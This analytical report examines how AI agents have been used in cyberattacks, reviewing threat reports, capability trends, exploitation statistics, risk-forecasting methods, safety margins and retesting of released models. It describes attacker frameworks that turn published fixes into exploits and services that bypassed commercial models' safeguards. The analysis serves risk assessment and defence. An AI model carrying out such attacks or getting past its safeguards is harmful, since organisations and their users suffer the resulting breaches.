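Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its new collection of cases, none of which involved its strongest models. In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets, and gained access to at least 14. In another, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

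People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also cautioned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. It found no entirely new kind of attack. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, but it was a timing error of a familiar type.

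According to Anthropic, attackers in every class it investigated had by then adopted the way of working it described in November 2025. This time it published technical traces for several operations, which partly answers the earlier critics. But the report is still one company's account of its own customers, so Google's reports are useful as a separate check.

Google's September report described a criminal who broke into a company's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used them to attack others. He used a coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the AI agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without his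 help. But Google said it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use, and described the change as gradual.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a tool that could use several models, some of them running on the attacker's own machines. The tool compared a web application's code before and after a security fix, identified the flaw that had been fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human approval. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker had automated the discovery of a flaw, the writing of the exploit and the break-in. The tool was rediscovering flaws that the software's maker had already fixed, which is easier than finding unknown ones.

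Google's view of attackers' methods had barely changed since January 2025. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

### What each report would have led a reader to expect

| Evidence at the time | Reasonable expectation | What later reports described |
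|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025: help with ordinary tasks | More attacks of familiar kinds, with people carrying out the steps | Familiar kinds of attack, but agents carrying out many of the steps |
| Google, November 2025: malware that calls on a model | Self-changing malware becomes a major threat | Mostly experiments by February; agents running attacks from outside the malware mattered more |
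| Anthropic, November 2025: GTG-1002 | Other state-backed groups follow | They did, and so did criminals and a lone hacktivist |
| Google, February 2026: no agents in real attacks | Agents matter little for some time | A six-hour campaign run by agents in the following quarter |
| Google, May 2026: an AI-developed zero-day | A wave of attacks on unknown flaws | A modest rise in zero-days, and a steeper one in attacks on known flaws |
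| Google, September 2026: no fully autonomous pipelines | Full automation is still some way off | A tool that went from a published fix to an attack, two months later |

From the earlier evidence, readers would have predicted the kind of attack well, but not who or what would carry it out. The claim of "no new capabilities" was true in January 2025, and a similar claim about methods was still largely true in November 2026. But one person with agents could now do work that had required a team, so it was wrong to conclude from "no new capabilities" that little would change.

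The errors went in both directions. Someone who extrapolated from the most novel item in a report, such as self-changing malware or the AI-developed zero-day, would have expected too much of that technique, while relying on Google's statement that it had not seen something would have led them to expect too little. Of the six expectations, the one based on GTG-1002 held up best, although critics doubted that case most.

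Google's explicit warnings predicted what followed better than its summaries of current evidence did. In February it expected experiments with AI malware to increase and more agent-based tools to appear on the criminal market, and in April it warned of the period of risk. But these warnings contained no numbers, so they were hard to get wrong. Its newest warning is more exact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of November 2026. Even this forecast will be hard to score unless Google says whether an attack counts as fully autonomous when a person chose the target.

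### Stronger models, better scaffolds or closer attention

Between January 2025 and November 2026, models improved, attackers obtained better scaffolds, and companies looked harder for misuse. Each of these changes could make later reports more alarming.

Scaffolds clearly spread among attackers. In February 2026, Google described a Chinese state-backed group telling Gemini that it was trying out Hexstrike, a set of hacking tools that models can use. By May, Google had seen an attacker use Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm, along with a memory system that recorded what the agent had learned about its targets. Anthropic reported that several groups used PentAGI, which anyone can download, or tools derived from it. In November, Google named PentAGI and three similar frameworks as increasingly popular with attackers.

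Some of these attackers did not need the best models. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sent a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which returned instructions on where to tap or swipe. The malware's designers had reduced the problem to small decisions that a weak model could make. Attackers also experimented with a plug-in for Claude containing lessons from more than 85,000 real software flaws. The plug-in might help a model find weaknesses it would otherwise miss, without further training.

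Stronger models may also have contributed to the increase in autonomy. The frameworks depend on a model that can recover from errors over a long task, and AISI's tests show that this ability improved a great deal. The attackers in Anthropic's cases also had access to newer models than GTG-1002 did. Stronger models may also have helped attackers write the frameworks. But no report compares an old and a new model in the same framework against similar targets, so the evidence can't show how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the frameworks.

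Google also became able to see more misuse, which accounts for some of the apparent change in attackers' behavior. Its January 2025 findings came only from use of Gemini, so they could not have included an operation like GTG-1002, which ran on Claude. Later editions added investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and covered other companies' models. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had become better at connecting misuse of Gemini with real attacks.

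Delays in reporting can have the same effect. Google's November report described a campaign in which attackers used language models to test known flaws, draw up lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The campaign took place in August, before the September report. A statement that investigators have "not yet observed" something may already be out of date when they publish it.

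Anthropic and Google seemed to disagree in September. Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human supervision, while Google reported no fully autonomous pipelines. They may have seen different attackers. Google may also have counted a pipeline as fully autonomous only if no person was involved at any stage, in which case their summaries could differ even if the threat was the same.

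Researchers could separate some of these causes. Testers could run a 2025 model in a 2026 framework on the same practice network. A company that kept its 2025 records could search them again with its current detection methods, and if it found many more operations like GTG-1002, closer attention would explain more of the increase.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI's measurements avoid some of these problems, because it gives every model similar tasks under the same conditions. It fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models. If the horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

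H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and d determines its slope. AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason before answering first appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for an 80% success rate. Getting from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the slower of these estimated rates and 23 months at the faster one. About half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best models of its time, so this comparison exaggerates the error, but even allowing for that, both trends predicted slower progress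 than occurred.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth in a year. The trend therefore described past models consistently, but the check could not test whether it would hold for the next models, which did not follow it.

The results for the newest models are also the least precise. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, so a model that solves every task could have a horizon of 12 hours or 100. Solving all six tasks is also, on its own, weak evidence that a model meets the 80% success rate that AISI's measure requires. If we treat the six as a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model with a 61% chance of solving such a task would still solve all of them 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

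The task times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest, and relied on estimates for the rest. Errors in the times for long tasks alone would change the slope of the trend, since only the latest models can do those tasks, while doubling every task's time would shift the line without changing its slope. AISI's token limit also affects the trend. METR's results on software tasks provide some outside support, as they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

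For these reasons, AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and "not a future prediction". It says it is unclear whether the two newest models mark a faster trend or an isolated jump. A planner who needed a forecast and extended the line anyway would have underestimated progress in both November and February. AISI also expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, but two did. Three underestimates in a row suggest a tendency to underestimate progress, though they are not independent, because faster general progress could explain all three.

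### Attackers exploit more flaws, mostly known ones

AISI tested undefended systems, so its results can't show what happened to real victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) contains more relevant figures. The number of software flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

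The table gives the main counts as monthly averages because the 2026 figures cover only eight months. The figures for known flaws are the totals minus the zero-days.

| Flaws that attackers exploited, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | up 67% |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 | up about 38% |
| Known flaws | about 3 | about 6.5 | roughly doubled |
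| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | fourfold |

Zero-days had been fairly steady before that, with Google counting 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Eleven a month would make 132 in a year, more than in any of those years. But Google cautioned that the numbers are small enough for a single company's disclosure schedule or a burst of attacks to shift them (as quoted in ITPro, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

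Google thinks it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study published fixes and turn them into attacks more quickly. That fits exploit_agent, and Ament and colleagues' Firefox tests showed that an open-weight model could do it. Another possible explanation is that attackers had far more disclosed flaws to choose from, since newly disclosed high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

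Defenders' use of AI adds to that number. A research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. An attacker can therefore benefit from AI without using it, if someone else's model finds the flaw and the victims are slow to install the fix.

The small rise in zero-days is harder to interpret. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either models are not yet good enough to find many important unknown flaws, or states and brokers are finding them and keeping them secret. He considers the second explanation less likely, but one of Anthropic's cases gives it some support. Chinese-speaking operators had agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, and kept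 working exploits in a private collection. Google's count would not include these until investigators caught someone using them. Attackers may also see little reason to use a zero-day when so many victims have not fixed known flaws.

### How far ordinary criminals have taken up AI

Threat reports are a poor source on ordinary criminals because companies select striking cases. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist said that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI in some way and to have benefited from it. He may be right, but this is an expert's assumption rather than a count, and it covers any use from translating an email to running a team of agents.

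There is better evidence that criminals want access to strong models. Some steal API keys and sell them, while others use a victim's account to run their own attacks. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a service advertised as having its own criminal model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Some buyers get cheated. One group sold "discounted Claude" that was really a different model, and its software stole customers' login details. This market shows demand, but not how many buyers go on to commit crimes they could not have committed before.

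Cost and a lack of skill still seem to hold some criminals back. In September, Google said the price of the best models and of powerful computers was one of the main barriers to using AI for crime. A stolen key makes that price less of an obstacle, and ready-made frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI lowers the barriers for everyday criminals.

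The known cases show that criminals without state backing can run agent-based attacks, which was not clear from GTG-1002, but they don't show what share of criminals do so. To measure that, investigators would need to examine a representative sample of intrusions, including routine ones, and record how much AI contributed to each. Even then, they would miss AI use that left no trace on the victim's systems.

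### Whether harm has kept pace with capability

The midpoints of 2025 and of January to August 2026 are ten months apart. At AISI's February rate, a doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about 4.4-fold in that time, and the newest models exceeded that rate. The number of exploited flaws rose by two thirds. The high-risk group grew about fourfold, nearly as much as the horizon, but this may be a coincidence, because a model that can do tasks four times as long does not necessarily let attackers exploit four times as many flaws.

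None of these counts measures harm directly. Attackers who use ten flaws against 20 organisations each have 200 victims. If agents let them use the same flaws against 200 organisations each, the number of victims rises to 2,000 but the number of exploited flaws stays at ten. This matters for cases like the PaperCut campaign, which had hundreds of targets. Damage per victim can also fall as attackers break into more organisations, because they may pick less valuable ones or lack the time to extort them all.

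Realised harm has probably risen, given the speed of the documented break-ins and the growth in exploitation. But the evidence does not show that harm has risen as fast as capability, and it may have lagged. People still choose targets and turn stolen data into money, which limits how many victims they can handle. Google also found that the new frameworks are fast but not stealthy, and leave plenty of traces that defenders can notice. It expects attackers to become stealthier, so this advantage may not last long.

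## Forecasting methods, safety margins and repeated testing

Someone who simply extrapolated from the cyber evidence of 2025 would have predicted the right kinds of attack but underestimated the speed of progress. Forecasters have tried to do better by testing current models harder, modelling the whole path from capability to damage, and asking experts. Developers can also keep a safety margin between a model's measured capability and the level they judge dangerous, in case a forecast is somewhat wrong.

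### A strongly elicited model as a stand-in for its successor

The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast what later models will do. A forecaster would test a current model with a plain prompt, then test it again with the best available tools, scaffold and number of attempts. The higher score would serve as an estimate of what people will get from a later model with ordinary use:

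C(old model, best methods) ≈ C(new model, ordinary methods).

The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how far ahead such a forecast looks. If the enhancements are worth g times the training compute, and developers multiply training compute by k each year, the forecast looks ahead

ln(g) / ln(k) years.

If k is 4, a fivefold gain corresponds to about 14 months and a twentyfold gain to about 26 months. Developers also find better training methods, which would shorten both periods.

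The institute claims only that the method shows promise. Results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games, allow an informal check. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 38.3% by letting it keep its earlier reasoning. A forecast from that score would have been too low, because the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A forecast from the 99.95% that Strands Agents reported for Opus 5 would have been far too high. Both comparisons are rough, because the scores may not come from the same games, and Opus 5 and Astra come from different companies.

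A better test would take a set of older models and use only the elicitation methods that existed when they came out. Researchers would use the results to predict how the next year's models scored on dozens of tasks, then check whether these predictions were more accurate than those from a simple trend line. The test would be fairly cheap to run on old open-weight models.

The method should work best for tasks that a current model sometimes completes, since Kim and colleagues found that a better scaffold mostly made a small model more reliable at tasks it could already do. It would probably miss a task that requires a skill the current model lacks entirely. It also predicts only what an ordinary user will achieve, and a skilled attacker using next year's methods could do better.

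### From benchmark scores to expected damage

A forecast of test scores still leaves open how much harm will follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the harm itself, using the formula

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They built nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on other governments. For each scenario, they first estimated the risk in a world where AI gives attackers no useful help, mostly from data that predates criminals' widespread use of AI. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before, and multiplied these chances because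 an attack succeeds only if every step does.

Next they connected these factors to AI. From about two dozen benchmarks they chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve all the tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each estimate, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

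This takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Even that scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert, because it had ten factors and five levels of difficulty. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

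The ransomware scenario shows how the calculation works. The attackers, who rank in the middle of a five-level scale of ability, break in through a flaw in one of the company's internet-facing applications. They steal the company's data and encrypt it, so that they can extort the company twice. The table simplifies the attack to three steps, and all its numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
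|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then taking over more machines | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then stealing and encrypting the data | 60% | 70% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |

Without AI, 9% of the attempts succeed (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), resulting in 180 successful attacks and $36 million of damage a year. With AI, 16.8% succeed, for about 605 attacks and $133 million. The damage is 3.7 times as high, although no factor in the table has doubled.

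The experts' uncertainty also affects the result. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an expert thinks 30 attempts is most likely but anything from 20 to 100 is possible, the mean is 40, and the expected damage rises to $177 million. A computer then draws random values from one expert's distributions and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times with different experts gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

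In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. An AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it considerably further. All four factors contributed to the increases. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

For the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences grow when the factors are multiplied. If one group's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large as the other's, its total is an eighth as large. Some human estimates were also questionable. One expert gave a value for the world with AI that was only a third of the value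 without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter.

Murray and colleagues warn that their results illustrate the method and are not a forecast, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, so the results do not reflect the safeguards on hosted models. Neither benchmark measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although some scenarios depend on it.

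The approach is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much more dangerous" may find that they agree on everything except how many new criminals it attracts. Investigators and insurers could later compare some of the estimates with actual attacks, which would begin to show how accurate the method is.

### Expert forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions

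In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the same 1.5% for several other hypothetical capabilities.

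The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing problems with complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Most of the forecasters had not expected AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

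The institute's next survey was about the laboratory trial with novices, and this time most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) breaks down the forecasts by group. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Who completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
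|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts came between the two groups. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that skill at forecasting matters more than knowledge of virology.

The experts therefore predicted that AI would do well on a written test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. These errors partly cancel out in a forecast of harm, but errors in future forecasts may not.

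The laboratory survey did not find the higher risk estimates that the earlier study implied. It took place after August 2025, by which time o3 had already matched the virologists. If its participants had agreed with the earlier panel, their median estimate of the risk in 2028 would have been close to 1.5%. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's estimate without any new capability. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some people may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to take it as settled that the risk will be 1.5% if AI passes this test.

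When the forecasters learned the result of the trial, their median estimate fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial with current models would test those predictions.

The estimates of outbreak risk are much harder to test. A year without an outbreak is almost equally likely whether the true risk is 0.3% a year (a 99.7% chance) or 1.5% (a 98.5% chance). It would take about 250 years without an outbreak to make the lower estimate 20 times as well supported as the higher one. In practice, we can judge such forecasts only by the forecasters' record on questions that are settled sooner, such as test scores and trial results.

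Experts also predicted that countermeasures would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the increase, if frontier models also had to stay proprietary and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Neither measure is fully in place today.

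Broader surveys produce higher figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The concern they named most often was weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy, so these figures do not contradict the much lower estimates for a deadly epidemic.

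### Predicting the first major attack

Experts can only estimate the probability of events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts write and refine detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and combine them with numerical estimates like those insurers make. The scenarios widen the range of events that analysts consider, and the estimates keep them from judging a scenario more likely than it is because it is vivid.

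*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an imagined disaster. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper expects whoever carries out a major attack to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. He thinks a developer can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse by combining all the available protections.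 Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards for at most a few thousand dollars, and he counts about 15,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have already been removed.

An attack using a well-protected closed model would prove this expectation wrong, but little else would, so it is a fairly safe prediction. It may also be hard to check, because investigators do not always learn which model an attacker used. Google, for example, could not identify the model behind the zero-day exploit it reported in May.

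Casper's prediction about timing is easier to test. Open models have trailed closed ones by about six months, so he expects an open model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Evaluators can check this by running the same tests on all of these models. A match by then would show that the lag is still about six months, but not that a major attack is close. He says it is hard to predict when one will happen, and speaks of credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

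He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks because less of the research is public. He mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. That is evidence of some capability, but he says nobody knows how much the models could help under the best elicitation.

### How large a safety margin has to be

Since all of these forecasts can be badly wrong, a developer may prefer to act before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. The rule is

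restrict the model when measured capability ≥ danger level − safety margin.

Suppose a developer considers a score of 40% on a hacking test dangerous, and its new model scores 25%. Without a safety margin, the developer releases the model. If someone then builds a scaffold that adds 20 points, the released model scores 45%, which is over the limit. With a margin of 20 points, the developer would have restricted the model from the start because it scored above 20%.

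Davidson and colleagues proposed a buffer of this kind, in which protective measures take effect at capability levels below those that currently seem hazardous. Developers can use their estimates of compute-equivalent gain to help choose its size, by asking whether a model would still be safe if it performed like one trained with, say, five times as much compute. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single good technique could exceed that margin.

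A 20-fold margin would cover more of them, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would have to restrict a model about two years before ordinary training produced a dangerous one. Customers would lose useful features and might switch to a competitor with a smaller margin.

Different dangers need different safety margins, because enhancements help with some tasks far more than with others. A large margin makes more sense for hacking, where tools and longer runs have greatly raised scores, than for a task where extra elicitation has repeatedly failed to help.

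The margin also has to last until the developer can next change its decision. Suppose that every six months, new methods improve an existing model as much as doubling its training compute would. A company that retests a hosted model twice a year needs a twofold margin. If people use an open model for four years, its developer needs a margin of 2⁸, or 256-fold, on the day of release. The real figure is probably lower, because returns from combining enhancements seem to diminish. Still, a margin adequate for a hosted model may be far too small for an open one.

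### What the rules ask of developers

A margin measured from a poor test gives little protection, so developers also need a standard for elicitation. Google DeepMind's standard is to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but the company admits there is no clear point at which testers should stop. A team can stop when further attempts have brought no improvement for some time, but it may only have run out of ideas.

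The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a similar standard. Developers who sign it commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about, and to keeping a safety margin that allows for inadequate elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. For their most capable models, they must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code does not set a numerical margin, so two companies can comply and still disagree about whether the same model is safe to release.

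The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline on misuse also recommends a margin, in its case between the estimated risk and the risk the developer has decided to tolerate. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. That makes sense, but it requires an estimate of risk, which most companies' safety frameworks do not produce.

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues criticized typical safety frameworks for not measuring risk itself. Under these frameworks, a developer tests whether a model has reached a certain level of capability and, if so, adds certain protections. The developer therefore cannot tell how much the protections reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Testing each capability separately can also miss dangerous combinations. A model might stay just below the limits for finding flaws, writing exploits and moving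 through a network, and still be able to carry out a complete attack.

Their own models are not yet a reliable alternative, because the estimates are too uncertain to set a limit. A developer could still use such a model to check its rules, for example by calculating whether the expected damage just below the limit is already unacceptable under the more pessimistic experts' assumptions.

### Testing a released model again

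A developer does not have to predict every future method if it can keep testing the model after release. It should run the same version of the model on the same tasks, once with the original methods and once with the best new ones. Repeating the original methods shows whether the test itself has changed. The difference between the two scores is the improvement that the safety margin had to cover.

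Repeated tests would also provide a better basis for setting margins. Suppose that four tests at six-month intervals found improvements of 3, 8, 4 and 15 points. A developer might choose a margin of 15 points, because that would have been enough every time. But if all five periods are alike and their order is random, the next improvement has a one in five chance of being the largest yet. In general, the chance after n tests is

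1 / (n + 1).

To reduce the chance to 5%, the developer would need 19 earlier results, or nine and a half years of tests on one model. Companies could learn faster if they pooled results from many models, although improvements in one model may be of little use for predicting improvements in a very different one.

How often retesting is practical depends on the test. AISI could repeat its hacking tasks on one model for a few thousand dollars plus staff time, but a laboratory trial that lasts more than a year is too slow to repeat after every improvement in tools. For biology, a developer could rerun written tests often and run an occasional trial to check whether the written scores still predict performance in the laboratory. A fixed schedule can be too slow if a powerful new scaffold appears a week after the last test, so a developer might retest whenever outsiders report a large gain.

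A bad result is most useful if the developer can still act on it. A company that hosts the model can extend its filters, limit how long the model works on a task, ask customers for identification, or withdraw the model. It can also search its records to see whether anyone has already used the new method.

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options and, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, cannot detect patterns of abuse. Retest results can still give software makers a reason to deliver fixes faster, or give the developer a reason not to publish the next model. But the most important test of an open model is the one before release, when testers know the fewest methods.

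Being able to withdraw a hosted model also helps little if the company is unwilling to do it. The company may hesitate because customers have built products on the model, or because the evidence of new danger is only a few extra points on a test. Publishing in advance which results would lead to which restrictions could make the decision easier. The company would also have to act before attackers adopted the method that raised the score, and they may have found it first.

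### When a test can no longer measure improvement

Forecasts, safety margins and repeated testing all depend on tests that can distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in its models' capabilities. Such tests are saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly every task, so a much better model can score only slightly higher.

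Suppose a hacking test has 50 tasks, and a developer sets the danger level at 80% with a safety margin of 20 points, so it must act once a model scores 60%. One model scores 55%. The next scores 100%, passing both the action limit and the danger level between two tests. The developer knows it has to act, but not how much protection the model needs. By the rule of three, 50 successes out of 50 suggest a true success rate of at least about 94% on tasks of this kind, but the test doesn't measure how well the model would do on harder ones.

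If the developer thinks the real danger begins above the highest level the test measures, a perfect score does not show whether the model is dangerous or safe. The developer can no longer calculate how far the model is from the danger level, so it does not know whether any safety margin is left.

The other methods also stop working once a benchmark is saturated. Better elicitation can't raise a score of 100%, so a strongly elicited model's score can no longer be used to forecast its successor's, and a retest can't detect the effect of new tools. In Murray and colleagues' models, the highest capability level is an AI that solves every benchmark task, so any stronger AI gets the same damage estimate. They chose benchmarks that were far from saturated, but scores on Cybench had already risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by autumn 2025.

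The obvious remedy is a harder test, but one takes longer to build, and models may improve in the meantime. The tasks have to be long and realistic, and skilled people have to attempt them so that the evaluators know how difficult they are.

Evaluators can keep an existing test useful for longer by measuring the cost or time per success as well as the success rate. If one model solves every task for $100 each and its successor does so for $5 each, both score 100%, but a criminal can afford 20 times as many attempts with the newer one. These measurements don't show whether the model can do anything harder. To find that out, the developer has to rely on trials with people, reports from outside experts and its own staff's judgement, all of which are slower or less exact than the tests they replace. With weaker measurements, the developer needs a larger safety margin to maintain the same level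 of protection.
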